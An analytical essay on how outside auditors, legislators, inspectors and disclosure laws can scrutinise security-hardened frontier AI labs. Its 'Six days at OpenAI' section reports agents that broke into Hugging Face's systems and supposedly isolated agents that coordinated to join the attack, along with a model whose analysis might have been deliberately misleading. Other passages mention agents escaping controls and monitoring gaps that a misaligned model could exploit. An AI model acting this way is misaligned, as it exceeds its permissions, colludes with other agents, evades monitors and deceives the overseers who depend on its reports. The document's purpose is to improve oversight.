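Courts can force secrets into the open, as they did with the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic. But the government can ask a judge to keep evidence out of a case by claiming it contains state secrets. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim in 1953, after the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the report would reveal secret equipment. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained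 little about the equipment. A person harmed by a model that a lab built for an intelligence agency could face the same obstacle.

Commercial lawsuits have a milder version of this problem. Companies often persuade judges to seal documents that contain trade secrets, but the judge and the other side's lawyers usually still see them.

### Legislatures

Members of Congress can hold public hearings, demand documents and receive classified briefings. At a June 2026 hearing, Andy Ogles, the chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, promised to watch closely how CISA carried out the new order on testing models (transcript in Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said at the same hearing that classification probably hides serious mistakes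 by government AI systems.

Congress can still learn about such mistakes when they are classified, but its members have a harder time using what they know. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a counterterrorism law, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked an order for millions of phone records.

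The August framework was not published, and five senators had to write and ask how it worked, which is the best evidence that legislators can see less than they used to. This may change, because the incoming Democratic majorities plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. House members from both parties have also formed a caucus that will investigate the causes of AI failures with help from contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies.

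Some bills would give information to the executive branch but not necessarily to anyone else. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes one that would have the Pentagon create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Because the Pentagon is a customer of these companies, reporting to it does not replace reporting to Congress.

State legislators have passed the most important US disclosure laws, but they generally have no security clearances and no right to see federal secrets. When a lab moves sensitive work into classified federal contracts, they can no longer see most of it.

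### Foreign governments

Britain has had better access to American labs than any other foreign government. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found ways past the filters, and the companies used these findings to improve their safeguards. There is no public evidence that Britain has lost this kind of access, though the secret August framework could restrict it.

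Export controls could also restrict outside scrutiny if the government required a licence before a foreign official could see a model's technical details. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a group that the leading labs support, told the June hearing that companies needed clearer guidance on export controls when they share information about threats. Without it, a cautious company lawyer may refuse a request that the rules allow.

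The European Union gets information through its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign must describe how they have used a model internally and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, so EU officials could know things about an American lab that most Americans don't. Most other governments have neither Britain's testers nor the EU's market, and they depend on what the labs publish.

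### What disclosure laws let a lab leave out

Labs have more legal duties to disclose than they did at the start of 2025, which is the best reason to doubt that scrutiny is simply shrinking. California enacted SB 53 that September. The law, which AGORA's archive of AI laws lists as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and for protecting unreleased model weights, and to report on each new model when they deploy it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York has passed a similar law.

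A 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law only requires developers to say how they use outside assessors and how much those assessors were involved. In late May 2026, Illinois lawmakers sent their governor a bill that would require audits, Representative Delia Ramirez told the June hearing.

SB 53 lets a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. The developer has to describe what it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. If a lab wrote that it had removed two paragraphs about network monitoring because they would help an attacker, a reader couldn't tell whether the lab's monitoring was excellent or almost nonexistent. The law doesn't set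 up routine review of redactions, although the attorney general can sue over a document that doesn't comply.

A developer can also cite national security even if no official has classified the information, which leaves a private company to judge what would harm the country. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

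Several other provisions limit what the public can learn:

- Reports of serious incidents, summaries of internal risks and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. State staff may read the internal-risk reports only if they have a "specific need to know".
- From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming companies. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.
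- SB 53 gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, and its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful federal activity.

California's SB 53, the leading state disclosure law, requires a developer to report the theft of model weights only if it leads to death, injury or some other catastrophic harm. If a foreign state copied a frontier model and caused no such harm, the lab would not have to tell California, even though this kind of theft is central to the case for hardening.

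Congress may add to these duties. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reports, along with disclosures and audits when AI helps build its successors. A milder bill, summarised in the House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would set up a voluntary programme and a national database for reporting flaws. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects interest from both parties but is unsure what can become law while they divide control of Congress and the White House.

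### What labs could say about their internal models

Charnock and colleagues try to work out how much labs could safely disclose about models they use for their own research. They group the information into capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance. For each group, they consider how disclosure could harm the company's business, reputation or security.

Very little of the information they discuss is sensitive mainly for security reasons. If a lab revealed how much computing power it gives to internal models, competitors could guess its plans. If it admitted that its AI agents work for days without supervision, it might attract critics and regulators. Security is the main worry with safeguards, because a detailed description of how a lab monitors its AI agents could help a thief or a misaligned model avoid the monitors. But they think explaining how a lab trains a model to behave well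 usually wouldn't expose a weakness.

They recommend short public reports, with fuller private ones for regulators and trusted testers, whenever internal use changes significantly and at least every 90 days. If a lab will answer only a few questions publicly, they would start with these:

1. Which worrying behaviours does it watch for, and how would it respond?
2. How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
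3. What safety measures does it apply to internal models?
4. What share of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

These are sensible questions, and a lab could answer most of them in general terms without helping a thief much. The private reports are harder to judge. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record can later expose them, but it can do so only if someone else can compare it with what happened. They accept that outsiders can't verify much without access, and warn that pressure to publish might make a company look less carefully for its own failings.

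### Telling security secrecy from other kinds

A lab may keep something secret to stop spies, to stay ahead of competitors, or to avoid lawsuits and bad press. It can honestly give security as its reason while getting the other benefits. The kind of information a lab withholds is usually better evidence of its motives than the explanation it gives.

| Secret | Would it help a thief? | Who else does the secrecy keep out? | Likely main reason |
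|---|---|---|---|
| The layout of guards and alarms | Yes | Hardly anyone | Spying |
| An unpublished training method | Yes | Competitors | Spying or competition |
| How often AI agents escaped their controls | Very little | Regulators, critics and people who might sue | Liability and reputation |
| A former employee's criticism | Usually not | The public | Reputation |

If a lab stopped publishing something years before it began to worry about spies, fear of spies probably wasn't the original reason. A lab's secrecy may also be selective. If it tells investors how much of its code AI now writes, it can't easily claim that telling regulators the same figure would endanger national security.

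A more demanding test is to offer the lab a safe way to share the information. An auditor could pass the same checks as the staff, read the documents in the lab's secure room and take nothing out. If the lab still refuses, spying is probably not its only concern. The lab might reasonably object to an auditor who also works for a competitor, so the offer should include a choice of auditors.

Researchers could try to measure how much fear of spying reduces what labs publish by tracking many kinds of information. Suppose they follow 100 items at one lab, half of which would help a thief. Before hardening, the lab published 30 items from each half. Afterwards it publishes 15 that would help a thief and 25 that wouldn't, 20 fewer in all. If competition and fear of lawsuits account for five of the lost items in each half, fear of spying accounts for the other ten.

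That estimate probably overstates the role of spying, because information that helps a thief often helps a competitor too. Comparing the lab with a similar one that had not hardened would partly correct for this. No method can fully separate the security motive from the commercial one when the competitor is Chinese. An American lab that hides a training method from DeepSeek may be protecting both its profits and its country.

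### How much openness helps a thief

Some openness does help spies. A detailed public report could reveal which suppliers a lab uses, where it stores its best model and which alarms it lacks. Even a document that is harmless alone can become useful when a spy combines it with others. This is a good reason not to publish everything, but it applies mainly to details of the defences. Publishing the number of serious incidents in a year would give a spy almost no help in breaking in.

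Outside auditors add a different risk, because each is another person a foreign state could recruit. Suppose 50 employees can reach a secret and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of betraying it in a year. The chance of at least one betrayal is about 4.9%. Adding five equally trustworthy auditors would raise it to about 5.4%. That increase is small, but it would be larger if the auditors took notes home on badly protected laptops or learned the secrets of several labs.

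The auditors may also reduce the danger. In three weeks at Anthropic, Rein found weaknesses that its own staff had missed and that a spy might have found later. Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. AI labs can't fully meet that standard, because their secrets include methods that staff carry in their heads. But a lab whose defences depend on nobody knowing how they work will be vulnerable as soon as one guard or engineer changes sides.

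## Ways to let outsiders check a secured lab

A secured lab can let in a few outside auditors while staying closed to everyone else, but how much this helps depends on the terms. Even if auditors can read everything, the public learns very little when they can't publish any of it. Auditors also have a reason to go easy on a lab that can dismiss them.

| Arrangement | Who gets in | What they see | What they may publish | Who can remove them | How it tends to fail |
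|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside testers, for weeks or years | Models, logs and staff | What their contract allows | The lab, if it invited them | They grow too close to their hosts |
| Legally required auditors | A firm the lab hires | Records of whether the lab obeyed the law | Often only a summary | The lab, by hiring another firm | The lab picks a lenient firm |
| Secure rooms | Researchers who pass checks | Selected models and files | Results that a reviewer has cleared | Whoever runs the room | The lab leaves out what matters |
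| Cleared legislative staff | Congressional aides | Mostly what agencies know about the lab | Very little without the committee's approval | The committee, or officials who withdraw a clearance | They learn of a problem and can't discuss it |
| Inspectors general | Watchdogs inside government agencies | Agency files and documents they subpoena from companies | Reports without the classified parts | The president | The president fires them |
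| Whistleblower channels | Employees already inside | What their own work shows them | Usually nothing | Their employer | The employer retaliates |

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. At the end of the month, OpenAI let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the most detailed public account of outsiders working inside a frontier lab, describes what they found and the terms of their access.

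METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team about $400,000 worth of free use of its models to analyse the evidence. The original plan was for two days on site, but after the team pointed out gaps in the data in its drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They started with about 285 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the attack, and ended with about 1,300.

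The team also tested whether these records were complete. They picked 100 random messages between agents and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. Other auditors could copy this test, but the messages also came from OpenAI, so the test would not have shown whether the company had held back a whole batch of them. Nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI did so.

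Other limits were more serious. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal model that the team could not question or test. OpenAI said it had shut its own researchers out of that model too. The team could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly, and had to stick to seven agreed questions. These did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended or whether the company's planned repairs would be enough. The team also had far too much material to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents, to analyze it. The model made mistakes, and METR could not rule out that some of the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

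OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. In return, METR got a useful protection. It could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had cut anything important that the text doesn't mention, and it wrote that OpenAI had not. The published report still included plenty of findings that were bad for OpenAI, such as that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated and about 700 of them had joined the attack. One of the investigators also called the incident a major warning shot in a personal assessment on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

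One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that nobody should call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and refuse to invite METR next time. METR partly conceded this, writing that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from letting investigators in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stood by their conclusions. The commenter praised the work and blamed OpenAI for the terms, which seems fair, since OpenAI held most of the power. Still, the report gave the public some real scrutiny of the company, and it listed its own limits at length.

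METR had outlined a much fuller investigation in July. Researchers would try to trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes addressed the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and would need deep access.

The same LessWrong commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. The NTSB can subpoena evidence. The airline and the aircraft's manufacturer help with the technical work but don't control the report. The law bars the board from releasing cockpit voice recordings but lets it publish the relevant parts of a transcript. A similar body for AI could keep a model's raw reasoning confidential and still explain what went wrong.

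### Evaluators who stay

An evaluator who works at a lab all year can notice gradual changes that a visitor would miss, such as a monitoring team that keeps losing staff. David Rein of METR found new weaknesses at Anthropic in three weeks, but gradual changes take longer to see.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors full time at American nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Each plant normally has at least two. The inspectors pass security checks and can go almost anywhere in the plant without warning. They work for the government, so the plant can't dismiss them. The commission publishes most of their findings but withholds the details of security weaknesses. It moves inspectors to another plant after a few years so that they don't become too friendly with the people they inspect.

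This system has failed at times. On-site inspectors can miss a serious problem, and an agency independent of a company can still worry about the company's finances. Inspectors were based at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while acid ate a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of its reactor. Workers found the hole in 2002. The commission's inspector general later concluded that officials had let the plant delay a shutdown for inspection largely to spare its owner the expense.

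An AI lab could give evaluators similar terms by contract. They would pass the same vetting as employees, work only on the lab's own computers and have the right to see logs without asking the team that produced them. A separate body would pay them and decide when they left. The lab could remove an individual evaluator for breaking security rules, but it would have to accept a replacement and report the removal publicly. Otherwise, a lab could use a minor breach, such as a phone left in a pocket, to get rid of an awkward evaluator.

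### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the official text. It describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and prevents them from hacking into systems.
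2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force. It carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance (National Law Review, *Trump’s AI Accord*). Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the government appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, therefore complains in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.

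A former official at CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investment, criticizes the accord's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The former official explains that CFIUS agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A government lawyer would strike out "we believe each company should implement" because nobody can prove that a company has broken it. The word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly. This criticism is slightly harsh, since the text also describes the companies as "committed to doing this", but the text gives no date and no way to tell whether they have done it.

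The dates came later, on 3 December, when officials met the companies and the White House announced several milestones, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for setting up internal controls |
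| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet and review compliance |

These dates are progress, because outsiders can at least check whether a company has named an auditor by New Year. But companies are due to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what it will measure the company against. The board committee's deadline is only an aim. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. None mentions protecting model weights from thieves either, so an auditor could follow the accord without checking whether a spy could copy the model.

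A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, and it has often used this power against firms that ignored their own privacy policies. It might do the same to a company that advertised an audit it never had. But the FTC's chairman sits on the Super Intelligence Force, which answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The administration that praised the accord would therefore have a lot of influence over whether anyone enforced it.

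### Auditors that Illinois requires

Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers, the first state to do so according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315 (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act), on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

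In Illinois, the developer must give its auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, according to Wilson Sonsini. The auditor can therefore see the redacted material, unlike readers of the reports that California requires. The developer can impose its own security and confidentiality rules on the auditor. The auditor must also be independent and have suitable experience, according to DLA Piper (2026).

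On paper, this nearly reconciles security with outside checks. The auditor sees the secret parts, and the public learns whether an outsider was satisfied. The law firm MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed, said that the public would get a summary and regulators a redacted version of the report. If so, regulators may also see less than the auditor, who is paid by the company.

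A deeper weakness is the standard that auditors apply. Large developers must publish a framework covering catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the internal use of their models, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audit tests whether the developer has substantially followed the law's requirements for that framework. A lab that promised only modest security and delivered it could pass, even if it could not keep out a foreign intelligence service. The law does move from disclosing safety measures to verifying them, as Cooley (2026) says, but auditors can verify only the measures a company has promised.

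An auditor also needs to choose its own evidence. Suppose staff break a rule on access to the weights in 2% of sessions. An auditor who checks 30 sessions at random has a 45% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup>), and one who checks 150 has a 95% chance. If the lab picks the sessions, the auditor may learn nothing by checking more of them.

Commercial auditors have asked for rules about their own trade. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, points to a "giant loophole" in the White House accord and asks who will audit the auditors (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by an auditor, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers would profit from more auditing and from rules that kept out cheap rivals, but they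 are right about the danger they describe.

Unusually good evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI lab's safety is harder to measure than the smoke from a chimney, so rechecking would probably work less well. But a state could still assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund without settling how best to test a model.

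The European Union has tried weaker protections for its audits of large online platforms. An auditor can't have sold the platform certain other services in the previous year, and the platform must switch to another firm after ten years. DLA Piper describes two American ideas that might go further. A draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", would have the government license and oversee the organisations that developers hire as auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. An auditor that went easy on a client would risk losing its licence, provided the government was willing to revoke it.

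### A room for visiting researchers

An audit doesn't help researchers who want to study a model for their own purposes. Statistical agencies have long dealt with a similar problem. American economists can use confidential census records if they pass a background check, swear an oath and work in an approved room. Staff review the results before researchers can take them out, and a researcher who reveals someone's data can go to prison. Many useful studies have come from this arrangement, because economists usually need to leave with only a table of averages.

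A lab could offer the same arrangement for an unreleased model. Researchers would submit proposals to an outside panel, work on the lab's machines and take out only results that a reviewer had cleared. The reviewer could remove details that would help a thief, but not results that merely made the lab look bad. Other scientists would also need access to the lab's machines to repeat an analysis of the model's internal activity.

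Britain has tried something similar with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. From 2010, staff with British security clearances examined Huawei's products and source code at a centre in Banbury. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff. From 2014, a board led by the British security services oversaw the work and published a yearly report. By 2018 the board could give only limited assurance that the equipment was safe, and the next year it reported serious engineering faults, though it did not blame the Chinese state for them. So inspectors on a company's payroll can criticise it publicly, at least when an outside body oversees their work.

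The inspectors could not confirm that the code they read was the same as the code running in British networks. Inspectors at an AI lab would face the same problem, because the lab could show them a well-behaved model and use a different one for its own work.

Visitors could record the cryptographic hash of the model they tested, which is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. An embedded evaluator could later compare it with the hash of the model in use. Changing even one weight would produce a different hash, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash. The evaluator would need to run the comparison on a machine the lab couldn't tamper with, and repeat it after each update.

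### What cleared overseers catch and miss

Congress has tried to supervise secret work for half a century. Before 1975, it mostly left oversight of the intelligence agencies to a few senior members who asked few questions. After *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans, the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate.

The Church Committee had subpoenas, a large staff and access to secret files. It found that the FBI had tried to break up lawful political groups and that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders. It also revealed that three telegraph companies had given the NSA copies of international telegrams for 30 years. Analysts were eventually selecting about 150,000 messages a month. The companies cooperated voluntarily and very few people knew, so nobody was in a position to object. A voluntary partnership between an agency and an AI lab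 could stay hidden in the same way.

Congress then created permanent intelligence committees, whose staff hold clearances, and a secret court to approve surveillance inside the United States. These overseers caught some violations. In 2009 the court learned that the NSA had been checking new phone records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had passed the required test of reasonable suspicion. The judge restricted the programme until the agency fixed its procedures. But the court had no investigators of its own, and it found out because the government reported the problem.

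The overseers did much worse at judging whether the programme should have existed. More than a dozen judges on the court approved the collection of nearly all Americans' phone records after hearing only from the government. The intelligence committees also knew about the programme, but Senator Ron Wyden could only hint at his objections. In March 2013 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told him at a public hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Wyden knew this was false, but he couldn't explain why without revealing classified information.

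Edward Snowden's leak that June let other people examine the programme. In January 2014 an independent privacy board reported that the programme lacked a sound legal basis. The board found no threat to the United States where the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it in that form. Intelligence officials argued that the leak did great harm, and Snowden also took documents about lawful spying abroad. But people with clearances had looked at the same programme for seven years without publicly reaching these conclusions.

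Cleared overseers are fairly good at finding broken rules, especially if the agency keeps records and has to report its own mistakes. They are much worse at questioning the rules, because they hear from few people who disagree. For AI, that suggests trusting cleared staff to check whether the NSA ran its hacking test properly, but publicly debating how dangerous a model should be allowed to be.

Outside researchers also need their own workspace. When Senate staff began studying the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects in 2009, the agency had them work in a building it leased, on computers it supplied. It later removed more than 900 documents or pages it had given them, and in 2014 its inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed the staff's files. Researchers visiting an AI lab should probably keep their notes on a system that the lab can search only with an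 outsider's permission.

### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

An inspector general can make some checks that a congressional committee can't. For example, the NSA's inspector general could compare the agency's verdicts on AI models with the test results to see whether officials had favoured one company. Inspectors general have no blanket right to enter a private lab, but they can subpoena its documents.

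Inspectors general have exposed serious abuses. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general reported that interrogators had used unapproved methods, but the public couldn't read most of the report until 2009. The president can remove an inspector general. Federal law requires 30 days' notice to Congress, but in January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them without it. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

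Illinois's law sets up confidential reporting channels for whistleblowers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Such channels work best if the people who receive reports can also inspect the lab. An employee in a compartmented lab might know that her team's monitoring has stopped working but not whether another team has taken over. An embedded evaluator or an inspector general with access to both teams could find out in an afternoon, without revealing who reported the problem.

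Official channels can be dangerous for those who use them. In 2002 three former NSA employees and a former congressional aide complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that the agency was wasting money on a surveillance system. He largely agreed with them in a secret report. Five years later the FBI, looking for the source of a newspaper story, searched all four complainants' homes. Prosecutors never charged any of them, but other employees could easily have decided to keep quiet.

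### Sorting a safety report

Under all these arrangements, someone must still decide what the public may read. It is better to judge a safety report statement by statement, asking what a thief would do differently after reading each one, than to publish or withhold the whole report, as labs often do. The table sorts eight statements from an invented report.

| Statement in the full report | Would it help a thief? | What the lab could publish |
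|---|---|---|
| AI agents got past their controls 14 times this quarter | Hardly | All of it |
| Managers released a model after the safety team advised waiting | No | All of it |
| Security staff missed 5 of 20 staged thefts, all through the backup system | The route would, until someone fixes it | The count now, the route after the repair |
| 83 people can open the weight store, and here are their names | The names would | The number |
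| Monitoring ignores any task shorter than two minutes | Yes, and it could help a misaligned model too | That an evaluator found a gap, and whether the lab closed it |
| A supplier's network switches have an unrepaired flaw | Yes | Nothing until the repair |
| A new training method cut false answers by a third, using these steps | The steps would | The result |
| Full records of the agents' reasoning | Not for breaking in, but a rival could train on them | Short excerpts and paraphrases |

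The lab could publish two of the eight statements in full and part of five others. It would need to withhold all of the remaining one, about the faulty switches, but only for a while. Evaluators inside the lab would see all eight.

In METR's public report, for example, OpenAI allowed no more than 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though METR's private report had more than 100. METR paraphrased others and marked them with curly brackets. OpenAI also hid part of one agent's name, apparently because it revealed the size of the agent's computing budget. A competitor could learn something from the excerpts and the name, but neither would help anyone break into OpenAI. The company gave intellectual property as its reason for the cuts and did not claim that security required them. The cuts did little damage to the findings. METR's limited questions and lack of access to the main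 model left much bigger gaps.

Published figures can also reveal a weakness when combined. Suppose a lab says that two of its three sites take 20 and 25 hours to detect an intruder, then later reports an average of 30 hours across all three. A reader can work out that the third takes 45 hours (3 × 30 − 20 − 25), so a thief would know which site to attack. The lab could avoid this by publishing only the overall average, or by waiting until the slow site had improved.

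The lab should propose the redactions, since it knows its own defences best, but it shouldn't have the final say. An outside evaluator who had read the full report could object, and a small panel with access to it could decide within, say, 30 days. Readers still couldn't see the redacted text, but the lab would publish how many redactions were disputed and how many of those the panel upheld.
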